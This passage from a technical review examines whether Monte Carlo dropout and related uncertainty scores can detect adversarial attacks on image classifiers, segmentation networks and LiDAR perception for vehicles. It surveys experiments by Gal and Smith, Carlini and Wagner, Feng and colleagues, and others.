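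That experiment is a little circular because it infers distance from uncertainty. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (by the same two researchers as Smith and Gal's paper), measured distance more directly. They generated artificial digits with a model that turns each point on a two-dimensional map into an image. Because they had chosen the distribution of the points, they could calculate how probable any image was. As an attack altered the images, they became less probable on average, even while they still resembled the original digits.

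Gal and Smith discuss one counterexample, an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which the data came from two concentric spheres, one for each class. The network had trained on 50 million points, but an attack restricted to the spheres still found points that the network misclassified. These points were as typical of the data as any others.

Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) shows that these attacks have to leave the manifold if the network makes no error anywhere on it, because a small step along the manifold then cannot increase the error. But real perception models do make errors on ordinary scenes, and an attacker who finds such an error can recreate the scene without needing an unusual input.

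### What would an ideal Bayesian model do?

Gal and Smith also asked what would be enough to rule out adversarial examples completely. They take a problem with two classes and call a prediction confident if the probability of one class is above 1 − ε, where ε might be 0.1. Their idealised model averages many networks, each of which labels every training example correctly with probability 1. It must meet two conditions:

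- **Invariance.** The model ignores every change that leaves the true label the same, such as a small shift in a digit's position. Each training example then also stands for all its variants.
- **Fast-growing uncertainty.** Mutual information exceeds H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, everywhere outside small neighbourhoods of the training examples and their variants.

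The proof uses the continuity of the model's output, which gives every training example a neighbourhood where the prediction stays correct and confident. Outside these neighbourhoods, mutual information is above H(ε). Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so it is also above H(ε), and neither class can have a probability above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.325 nats, and a prediction with higher entropy is less than 90% confident. Every input therefore gets either a correct prediction or an unconfident one.

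A network with rotation invariance built in needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres correctly. A Bayesian network without this invariance would still have no adversarial examples, but it would be uncertain about nearly every point it had not trained on. In a car, such a model would raise the alarm on ordinary roads.

Gal and Smith stress that they have not proved that an idealised model exists. Nobody can list every change that leaves the meaning of a street scene intact, and Bortolussi and colleagues consider it unclear how to check the conditions in practice. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a practical method has to approximate, namely a score that rises quickly and without gaps in every direction away from the data.

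### Do real models disagree away from the data?

Bortolussi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect networks to disagree under attack. They prove that for any infinitely wide network that fits the data, another fits equally well but responds in the opposite way when an input leaves the data manifold. These responses cancel when averaged over the true posterior, so the average gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. The individual networks still respond in different directions, which should raise a score based on disagreement. The cancellation result assumes infinite width, the true posterior and a flat manifold, so it offers limited reassurance about a finite network with dropout.

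Gal and Smith tested a small network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on their artificial digits. Mutual information was higher for less probable images, as it should be if the argument is right. They then attacked the network and, for comparison, added random noise of the same maximum size. At the larger of the two sizes tested, the attack changed the label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the sampled one. Random noise changed 23% for the sampled network.

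The average predictive entropy of the sampled network was 0.59 for attacked images and 0.53 for noisy ones, so an alarm could hardly have distinguished them. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, likewise found that Bayesian networks responded to attacks much as they did to random noise. This weakens the last step of the argument, because disagreement may show that an input is unusual without showing that somebody has tampered with it.

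Feng and colleagues accept the theory behind the cancelling gradients, but attribute earlier experimental evidence of robustness, including results from Bortolussi and colleagues, to errors in the code. In their own tests, simple attacks defeated even networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They argue that an attack on a random model should target the averaged prediction, and that averaging gradients from separate networks is usually weaker. Gal and Smith drew a new network for every step of their attack, so their conflicting result, a low success rate, may partly reflect a weak attack.

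### Holes in dropout uncertainty

MC dropout has a more specific problem. Smith and Gal used a generative model to map MNIST onto two dimensions, turned points on the map back into images and measured the mutual information for each. The scores were reasonable near the data. Farther away, the map had "holes" where the images were nonsense but every pass confidently gave the same answer. For example, the network confidently classified an unrecognisable squiggle as a 2.

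Gal and Smith compared the same kind of map with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the holes, dropout gave a mutual information of zero while the more exact method did not, so the holes came from dropout's approximation. Variational inference penalises a distribution for including networks that the posterior rules out, but not for omitting networks that it allows. Dropout therefore tends to settle around one group of similar networks, which can all make the same mistake.

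An attacker can search for these holes without knowing the network's weights. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the map, computed the model's uncertainty score at each point and picked points that were far from any training example but had a low score. The model labelled 76% of the resulting images with more than 90% probability, compared with 60% for an attack that used gradients. They tested only 15 images, so the difference between the two methods means little, but the experiment shows that the holes are easy to find.

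Training several dropout networks from different random starts and pooling their passes helps, because the networks can settle in different groups. The pooled map had visibly fewer holes, though some remained. On photographs of cats and dogs, Gal and Smith found that the chance of an attacked image having higher mutual information than an unattacked one rose from 63% with one dropout network to 77% with five. On MNIST, pooling four networks cut an attack's success rate from 37% to 26%, but when the attacker could make larger changes, the rate fell only from 91% to 79%.

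### The case for mutual information

The choice of score computed from the Monte Carlo passes matters if the alarm is meant to respond to distance from the training data. Smith and Gal compared predictive entropy and mutual information by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the two digits, producing an image unlike any in the training data. Interpolating between the digits in the generative model's latent space produces plausible intermediate digits.

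Predictive entropy rose wherever the class was ambiguous, both for blends that looked like plausible digits and for those that looked like double exposures. Mutual information stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits and peaked for the double exposures. Halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs showed the same difference.

Smith and Gal also point out a weakness of mutual information. An attack typically lowers the probability of the current class or raises that of a chosen wrong one. If this gives one class nearly all the probability, both predictive entropy and mutual information must be low. An attacker could therefore lower the uncertainty score without knowing that the score exists. In Smith and Gal's test on cats and dogs, predictive entropy was usually lower for attacked images than for the others.

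### Just across the boundary, or deep inside the wrong class

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes. With MC dropout, each pass has a slightly different boundary. If an attack moves an image just across the average boundary, the image lies beyond the boundaries of some passes but not others, so the passes disagree and the uncertainty score rises. If the attack moves the image much farther, it lies beyond all of the boundaries, so the passes agree on the wrong class and the score stays low.

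A simple model shows how quickly the warning can fade. Suppose the passes' decision boundaries are normally distributed along the attack path, with standard deviation s, and each pass is fully confident on either side of its own boundary. At a distance d past the average boundary, the share of passes that still give the correct label is Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

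| Distance past the average boundary | Passes that still give the correct label | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 0.437 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.109 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.010 |

Using few passes makes an attack more likely to leave the score low. At two standard deviations, ten passes would all give the same wrong answer about 79% of the time, and the score would then be exactly zero.

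A larger change to the input can therefore be harder to detect. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image where the passes disagree most, while one that makes the largest change allowed may push the image past that region, to where they agree again. Gal and Smith's figures for the ordinary network are consistent with this. Its average entropy was 0.45 at the smaller attack size and 0.03 at the larger, which was lower than the 0.08 for images with random noise.

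The outcome also depends on how widely the boundaries are spread. For the network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.59 between the same two sizes. Li and Gal report a similar result for dropout networks, which were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps of pushing digits towards the label 0. By the time the networks were confident, the images looked like zeros to a human too. If that were true in general, an attacker could keep the score low only by turning an image of one object into an image of another.

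More recent results conflict. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty from MC dropout rose sharply when three standard attacks targeted a facial-attribute classifier, but a study of a much larger model found the opposite.

### Falling entropy in CLIP

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on those particular classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 image datasets, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 1/255 of their range, which is invisible to the eye. Average accuracy fell from 64.5% to between 0.5% and 4.1%, depending on which of three strong attacks they used. Predictive entropy also fell on most of the datasets,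 so the model was typically more certain of its wrong answers than of its answers to the clean images.

Lu and colleagues calculated entropy from a single pass. Random passes might still have disagreed, so the result does not prove that MC dropout would fail on CLIP. But it does show that an attack can ruin a model's accuracy without making the model look unsure, and that an attacker can cause a confident error without visibly turning one object into another.

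The proposed remedy is to retrain CLIP's image component on attacked images. The training rewards correct labels and penalises differences between the model's predictions for a clean image and for its attacked version, including differences in how much evidence the model assigns to its answer. Retraining raised average accuracy under the strongest attack from 0.5% to 30.6% and reduced or eliminated the fall in entropy, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 64.5% to 54.2%. The method did badly on specialised images such as satellite photographs, where its accuracy under one attack was 3%, while most competing methods reached 11% or 12%.

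This result is good for robustness, but less clearly for detection. If the training worked perfectly, clean and attacked images would get the same predictions and therefore the same score, so the alarm could not distinguish them. Lu and colleagues tested how well uncertainty identified wrong answers, not how well it identified attacks.

An engineer could also treat an unusually low score as suspicious. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, observe that attacked inputs may be either more or less spread out than clean ones in a network's internal features. They compare a group of inputs with a clean reference group, both on this spread and on how the features respond to small random noise. With groups of only ten attacked images, their test detected moderately strong attacks almost every time. But the test works on groups rather than single frames, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge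 that harmless changes in the data can also trigger it, so a car entering a tunnel might cause a false alarm.

### Attacks that leave the passes undisturbed

In all these experiments, the attack altered an image's pixels. Many attacks on vehicles work differently, and some of them should not make the outputs differ between passes. The cases below are predictions from how the method works rather than test results.

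Replaying genuine data is the clearest example of an attack that leaves the score low. If an attacker substitutes camera frames from a minute ago, every frame shows a real road recorded by the car's own camera. The passes should agree on what the frame shows, and they will be right. The frame is out of date, but the score doesn't depend on when the camera recorded it. The timing attack by Shahriar and colleagues, which delayed real LiDAR sweeps, is of this kind. A model with early fusion might give a higher score when an old sweep is paired with a new image, but only if such mismatches were rare in its training data. With late fusion, each model receives normal data.

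A crude false object, such as a scattered clump of spoofed LiDAR points, may raise the score because it probably looks unlike anything in the training data. As the forgery becomes more like the training data, the score should fall. If the spoofed points have the shape and density of a real car, the passes should agree that there is a car. Likewise, a camera model's passes should agree on the label "pedestrian" for a life-size photograph of one. Erasing an object can also leave the score low if the remaining points look like an empty road.

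An attacker who can tamper with the training data can remove the mismatch between that data and the attack input. If the training set contains stop signs with a certain sticker, all labelled as speed limits, a stop sign with that sticker resembles the training data. Every Monte Carlo pass uses a network that has learned the same false rule, so the passes can agree on the wrong label and leave the score low. An ensemble trained on the same data would learn the false rule too.

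Finally, the attacker may act after the perception model has finished and the uncertainty score has been calculated. If malware on the vehicle's network then deletes a pedestrian from the object list before the list reaches the planner, the score stays low because the passes consistently detected the pedestrian. The score also cannot reveal a fabricated object list that another vehicle sends instead of raw sensor data, because the receiving car has no input to run through its own model. Extra passes would not help in either case. Authenticating messages inside the car could expose the deletion, but it would not stop another vehicle from signing a false list.

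## How well has it detected attacks on image classifiers?

Most tests of uncertainty scores against attacks have used image classifiers, where success is easy to judge because the label is either right or wrong. In 2017, a dropout score caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, but in 2024 one did worse than random guessing on the same dataset. Both results can be correct, because the attackers in the two tests changed the images by very different amounts.

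### The 2017 claim

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed one of the first detectors based on dropout. They assumed that attacked images lie off the data manifold and took two measurements of each image. One was the variance of the network's outputs over 50 dropout passes. The other was a density estimate, which compares the image with training images that carry the label the network has just predicted:

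density(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, the xᵢ are the N training images with the predicted label, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, but the image's hidden-layer values are unlike those of real 8s, the density is low. The dropout score was meant to help when those values are close to those of real 8s.

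As a control, Feinman and colleagues made a noisy copy for every attacked image, with random changes of about the same size as the attack's. The detector had to separate the attacked images from both the normal and the noisy ones. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the two measurements into one score.

The detector's ROC-AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so guessing would give 50%.

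These figures are less impressive than they look. The logistic regression was trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. ROC-AUC also covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms for a car. If the scores of attacked and unattacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 92.6% would catch only about 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

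### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Carlini and Wagner included both measurements in their re-test of ten detectors. They tested the dropout score on its own with 30 passes, and found that the number of passes made little difference above 20. On MNIST, the score detected 96% of attacks by two simple methods, with a false positive rate below 1%.

They then used a stronger attack of their own, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The attacker did not know about the detector. The dropout score now caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The higher rate on CIFAR-10 surprised them because defences that looked good on MNIST usually did worse on photographs.

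In the re-test on CIFAR-10, the density estimate was higher for the attacked image than for the original 80% of the time, so most attacked images looked more normal. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell in 92% of cases under an attack also designed by Carlini and Wagner, but they used a version that alters few pixels by large amounts. Its changes had an average size of 2.70, compared with roughly 0.2 in the re-test (both measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). The networks also differed, but the size of the changes probably explains much of the conflict.

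Carlini and Wagner next gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the dropout check. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attack, but that result alone would have overstated the defence's robustness because they had chosen a poor method. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The successful attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST, their average size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

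Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew the method but had no access to the defender's network. This attacker trained a similar network on different data and attacked that instead. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images also fooled the defender's network and its dropout check, and 98% did so when the changes to the images were 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner counted this in the defence's favour because full access gave the attacker little extra help. But it also means that a carmaker would gain little protection by keeping its network secret.

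### The cats-and-dogs experiment and its errors

Smith and Gal tested whether uncertainty could detect attacks on realistic photographs. They took ResNet-50, already trained on a large image collection, and replaced its last layer with a dropout step and a new layer that distinguished cats from dogs. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The unattacked group contained both clean and noisy images, as in the test by Feinman and colleagues.

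Mutual information had an ROC-AUC of 66–73% against two attacks that refine the image over many steps, and 53–56% against a one-step attack. Predictive entropy scored 5–7% against the multi-step attacks, so the network was nearly always more confident about an attacked image than about an unattacked one. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful.

Even at face value, this detection was weak. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an ROC-AUC of 73% means catching about 7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Smith and Gal did not consider dropout alone a very convincing defence. They did think it made networks harder to attack, but their own figures cast doubt on that, because every attack changed the label more often with the dropout passes than without them, for example on 90% of images instead of 76%.

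Six years later, Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three errors. One was in batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network. This step normally uses fixed figures from training, but Smith and Gal had left it in training mode, where the rescaling depends on the other images processed at the same time. Clean, noisy and attacked images were processed in separate groups, so an image's score could depend on its group.

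Another error spoiled the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the picture, the noisy images became very similar to one another, and their mutual information was very low. The noisy images counted as unattacked, so the attacked images looked uncertain by comparison.

The last error weakened the attacks. The attack software applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into 73%, so the software computed its attacks from distorted confidence values.

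Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the experiment. Detection was no better than chance even against an attacker unaware of the check, and mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. A stronger attack, also designed to lower the uncertainty, cut the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

The theoretical case for mutual information does not depend on this experiment, but that case has lost its best evidence from realistic photographs. The re-examination did not cover Gal and Smith's separate finding that five dropout networks detect attacks on images of cats and dogs better than one does, so it is unclear whether similar errors affected that finding.

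### New tests of four inference methods

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared MC dropout, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the functions a network can represent rather than its individual weights.

The researchers measured detection by average selective accuracy. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and the researchers calculated the network's accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results.

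Suppose the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. The table shows its accuracy on the remaining images.

| Share of images rejected | Attacked images rejected first | Random rejection | Clean images rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Feng and colleagues give the average accuracy as 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst possible one. The exact averages are about 85% for a perfect detector and 15% for the worst possible one. The paper's figures for these two differ because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line until half the images have been rejected. For a perfect detector that has rejected a share r of the images, accuracy is actually 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches one half.

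The attackers had full access to the networks and, on a scale of 0 to 1, could change each pixel's value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which are standard limits in robustness research. The uncertainty score was predictive entropy. The table gives average selective accuracy for three attacks. The first two aimed only to make the network misclassify images, while the third also tried to lower its uncertainty.

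| Dataset and method | One-step attack | Multi-step attack | Multi-step attack that also targets uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST, mean-field variational inference | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST, function-space variational inference | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
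| CIFAR-10, mean-field variational inference | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

Some values in the one-step column exceed the 85% limit because the network still labelled some of the attacked images correctly. With MC dropout on CIFAR-10, for example, the network labelled 26% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 4% under the multi-step attack.

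The most worrying figure for a second line of defence is MC dropout's 22.85% on CIFAR-10. Attacked images usually had lower uncertainty scores than clean ones, even though the attacker had not tried to lower the scores. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would have flagged mostly clean images. Knowing about the check gave the attacker surprisingly little further advantage, and on MNIST the attack that ignored uncertainty was slightly more effective against dropout.

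Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the exception on MNIST, where it stayed at 60–63%, better than guessing, even though the multi-step attack made the network mislabel over 99% of the attacked digits. This fits Gal and Smith's finding that a more exact posterior has fewer regions of false confidence. But on FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored only 48% against the multi-step attack and 41% when the attack also targeted uncertainty. The network had only 100,000 parameters, so the results may not hold for larger networks.

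These tests used predictive entropy, which Smith and Gal had already found to be a poor detector. Mutual information might have given different results, because the two scores can rank images differently. However, both scores are low when the average prediction is very confident, and mutual information had shown no advantage in the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment.

Feng and colleagues also attacked a simpler use of uncertainty, recognising kinds of images the network has never seen. With MC dropout, a network trained on CIFAR-10 did this well for photographs of house numbers, with an average selective accuracy of 77.5%. When an attacker altered the house numbers to lower the network's uncertainty about them, the score fell to 15.3%, the lowest possible, because the detector rejected almost all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones.

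### How 95% detection and worse-than-random detection can both be true

Carlini and Wagner's attacker, who was unaware of the defence, moved images just across the decision boundary, where the dropout passes disagree. Feng and colleagues' attackers changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount to make the network as wrong as possible, which can push an image far enough into the wrong class for the passes to agree again.

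The standard attack budgets allow larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's attackers needed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total change of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker needed roughly 0.2, and their aware attacker needed 1.1. On MNIST, the fixed budget allows a change of up to 8.4, while the aware attacker needed 3.68. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but the standard budgets seem large enough to get past a dropout score without targeting it.

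The best evidence for this explanation was already in the 2017 paper, in which Feinman and colleagues ran one of their attacks in two versions. The first stopped as soon as the label changed, and the second continued well past that point for a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the average change to the image was 0.48 in the first version and 2.14 in the second. The dropout score rose above that of the original image for 83.4% of images in the first version, but for only 4.0% in the second. On MNIST, the corresponding percentages were 99.2% and 60.7%.

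Both versions used the same network, dropout score and type of attack, so the extra steps alone were enough to reverse the warning. The combined detector still had an ROC-AUC of 95% against the longer attack on CIFAR-10, which masked the failure of the dropout score. The density estimate almost certainly explains the 95%, since it fell for 98.8% of the images.

The 2017 and 2024 tests also differed in what the attacker targeted. Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker targeted the ordinary network with dropout switched off, while Feng and colleagues' attacker targeted the average prediction of ten random passes. The surest way to make that average wrong is to make most of the passes wrong in the same way, so the attacker reduced disagreement between passes as a side effect.

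An unaware attacker on the road has little reason to use the smallest change that works. A printed patch has to fool the camera from several distances and in different light, so the attacker would probably want a safety margin. The 2024 result is therefore more relevant to a carmaker, but it is not conclusive because Feng and colleagues leave open how detection varies with the size of the attack. A weak or clumsy attack may still be detected, as the results for the one-step attack suggest.

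### Testing a batch instead of a single image

USAD, the test that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, judges a batch of inputs together, which is easier than judging one image. They cite Florian Tramèr's result that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

The advantage comes from averaging. Suppose attacked images score half a standard deviation higher than clean ones on average. If the scores follow bell curves and the false positive rate is 5%, a detector that uses one image catches about 13% of attacks. The average of several independent scores varies less, so the same small difference is easier to detect. With ten images the detector catches about 48% of attacked groups, and with 50 it catches about 97%.

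Testing images in batches does not help if the test measures the wrong property. Carlini and Wagner earlier re-tested a batch detector that mainly compared the average position of two groups of images. It failed to detect their attack with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. USAD instead measures the spread of the network's internal features and their response to noise.

To set the threshold, USAD mixes the clean reference images with the new batch, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and records how much the groups differ each time. It raises an alarm if the difference between the reference images and the new batch is larger than 95% of these random differences. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% if clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

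USAD detected every attacked batch of ten CIFAR-10 images when the attack changed each pixel by up to 4/255. The best competing test detected 75%. When the attacker knew about USAD and tried to evade it, detection fell to 82% with ten images but returned to almost 100% with 20. When an attacker who knew about USAD made much smaller changes, it detected only 45% of batches of 50. But a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none of the images from an equivalent attack on it.

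These batches contained only attacked images. Detection becomes much harder when an attacker alters only a few images in a batch, as the next table shows for attacks of up to 8/255.

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

With one attacked image in a batch of 50, the alarm rate was 5%, the same as the test's allowed false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues show that when the share of attacked images halves, equally reliable detection requires roughly four times as much data. Enlarging the batch also helps less and less if the clean reference set, which had 100 images here, stays the same size.

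Driving produces a continuous stream of frames, so batches are easy to collect. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 50 takes about 1.7 seconds. The half-second attack that triggered emergency braking in the stereo-camera study would affect only 15 of those frames, or 30% of the batch. In a test with weaker attacks of up to 4/255, USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. The car might also have braked before the batch was complete.

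Zhou and colleagues tried the test on video, but not on driving scenes. They used 65 clips of people shooting arrows or applying eye make-up, with 40 frames in each. The test detected 81.5% of the attacked clips and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The reference frames came from clean clips of the same activity, but a car may not have a clean recording of the street it is driving along. Neighbouring frames also resemble one another, so 40 of them contain less independent information than 40 separate photographs.

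False alarms are also a problem. When Zhou and colleagues ran their test on clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, its two parts wrongly flagged 8% and 10% of batches instead of the intended 5%. A stricter threshold cut this to 1% and still caught over 99% of attacked batches. That is encouraging, but the two collections differ far less than a sunny road and a wet one at night.

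USAD gets its random variation from noise added to the images, not from dropout. The main experiments used 200 noisy copies of each image. An engineer could apply the same idea to dropout scores by comparing those from the last second or two with scores from normal driving, and treating both unusually low and unusually high scores as suspicious.

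## What do tests on driving scenes, LiDAR and shared vehicle data show?

Researchers have tried MC dropout against attacks on a LiDAR visibility map, on trajectory prediction and on a landmine classifier. None of these three studies measured how often an alarm would catch an attack or go off without one. The measured detection rates for driving scenes come from methods that run each network only once.

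### Uncertainty that rises under attack

A car that compares its view with another car's needs an estimate of what its own sensors can see. If the other car reports a pedestrian hidden from the first car by a lorry, the first car's lack of LiDAR points there doesn't contradict the report. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, studied how to estimate this field of view and how an attacker can distort it.

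Standard methods from computer graphics fit a boundary around the LiDAR points, so a false point in a hidden area can make the area look visible. Adding 100 to 150 spoofed points reduced these methods' precision (the share of cells marked visible that were visible) by 18% to 60%. A consistency check that relied on the distorted visibility map might treat another car's genuine report as fake.

Hallyburton and colleagues replaced the boundary with a neural network. The software projects the points onto a grid seen from above and counts how many fall in each cell. A U-Net, a common segmentation network, then estimates the probability that the sensor can see each cell. With MC dropout, the standard deviation of each cell's probability across the passes gives an uncertainty map. The proposed alarm flags cells whose variance exceeds a threshold based on clean data.

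The data came from CARLA, from a small indoor robot and from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. When a network trained only on clean data received spoofed points scattered evenly over the ground, its uncertainty rose markedly and its estimate of the visible area became wrong. A second line of defence needs uncertainty to rise when the estimate is wrong, as it did here. However, the evidence consists of example maps. The paper gives no true or false positive rates for the alarm, and its main text does not state the number of Monte Carlo passes.

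Evenly scattered points are also an easy case, because they look unlike any real scene. Another attack in the study placed dense clusters at chosen spots, as if to fake an object, but the uncertainty comparison covers only the scattered points. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that an attacker can get past simple filters by giving the false points the outline of a real object. They did not test whether such points would also leave the uncertainty low.

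Training on attacked data made the visibility map much more reliable. On attacked CARLA scenes, a network with MC dropout trained this way had 97% precision and found 85% of the visible cells. But because the network had already trained on spoofed points, they should raise its uncertainty less. An alarm based on uncertainty would therefore mainly be useful against attacks that the training had not covered.

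A network trained on clean CARLA scenes found 90% of the visible cells in CARLA but only 80% in nuScenes. If uncertainty changes along with accuracy, a threshold set in one environment could cause false alarms in another.

A rise in uncertainty can be hard to interpret even when a paper reports the scores. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. They applied dropout once, before the last layer, at a 10% rate, and used the variance over 100 passes as the uncertainty score. They reported attack results for five altered versions of a single grenade image.

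| Version of the image | Limit on the change (ε) | Uncertainty score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.222 | Correct |
| One-step attack | 0.001 | 0.278 | Wrong |
| One-step attack | 0.01 | 0.434 | Wrong |
| One-step attack | 0.05 | 0.555 | Wrong |
| Multi-step attack | 0.02 | 2.454 | Wrong |
| Multi-step attack | 0.03 | 5.614 | Wrong |

For both attacks, the score rose as the change to the image grew. But a noisy training image that the network classified correctly scored 0.839, more than any of the one-step attacks, so a threshold low enough to catch those attacks would flag the noisy image too. One attacked image is also too few to estimate a true positive rate. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and caution that other attacks may not show the same trend.

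The multi-step scores seem to contradict the CIFAR-10 tests, where strong attacks often lowered the uncertainty, but the studies may have measured different quantities. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. Scores of 2.454 and 5.614 must therefore come from something else, most likely the network's raw outputs before softmax.

Raw outputs can vary widely even when the passes agree. Suppose the winning class leads every other class by 10 in one pass and by 20 in the next. Both passes give it a probability above 99.9%, so a score based on probabilities would be almost zero, but the variance of the raw outputs would be large. Dropout also causes more variation when the values it removes are larger, and a strong attack may well produce large values. If this explanation is right, the variance of raw outputs could reveal some attacks that mutual information misses,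 which would be worth testing on more than one image.

### Alarm rates from a single pass

Proper detection rates exist for segmentation, but none come from sampling. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Maag and Fischer built a detector that uses only the class probabilities from a single pass through the network. They wanted to avoid the extra computation of an earlier detector that ran the network many times.

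The detector calculates three quantities for each pixel: the entropy, the total probability of all classes except the most probable one, and the difference in probability between the top two classes. It averages each quantity over the image and adds the average probability of every class. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the image is clean. The version that usually did best was trained on clean images and one weak attack, then tested on other attacks.

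The driving images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in German towns that includes 500 validation images. The attacker could have full access to the segmentation network, but Maag and Fischer assumed that the detector stayed secret, so the results apply to an attacker who is unaware of it.

Detection accuracy reached 100% in some cases. It reached 96.89% against an attack that erased pedestrians but left most of the output unchanged, even though averaging over the whole image should dilute such a local change. The attack may have raised the entropy far beyond the pedestrians, because it added noise to the entire image, changing colour values by up to a tenth of their range. A small sticker would not have that effect. Maag and Fischer also tested adversarial patches, which were easier to detect on the network whose output they disturbed more.

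Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the tests to five networks and more attacks. They also fed the full entropy map to a small neural network to preserve the location of the uncertainty. All scores still came from a single pass. Detection accuracy averaged 89.36%.

That average is optimistic, because it uses whichever of 40 thresholds gave the highest accuracy. If the errors were split evenly between clean and attacked images, a detector in a car would wrongly flag about 11% of clean frames, or roughly three a second at 30 frames a second. Both papers also measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, which is more useful for comparing alarms but still allows 1.5 false alarms a second at that frame rate.

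The detectors did poorly against a strong multi-step attack that aimed for any wrong label. Under this attack, the network often assigned large areas to a few classes with low uncertainty, much as an attacked image classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence. Some other attacks tried to make the network output the layout of a different street. These were harder to detect when the network predicted the false layout confidently over large areas than when uncertain patches remained.

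Transformers, a newer network design, were often harder to fool than convolutional networks, but attacks on them were also harder to detect. An attack that changes fewer pixels has less effect on an average over the image, so a more robust perception model may need a more sensitive detector.

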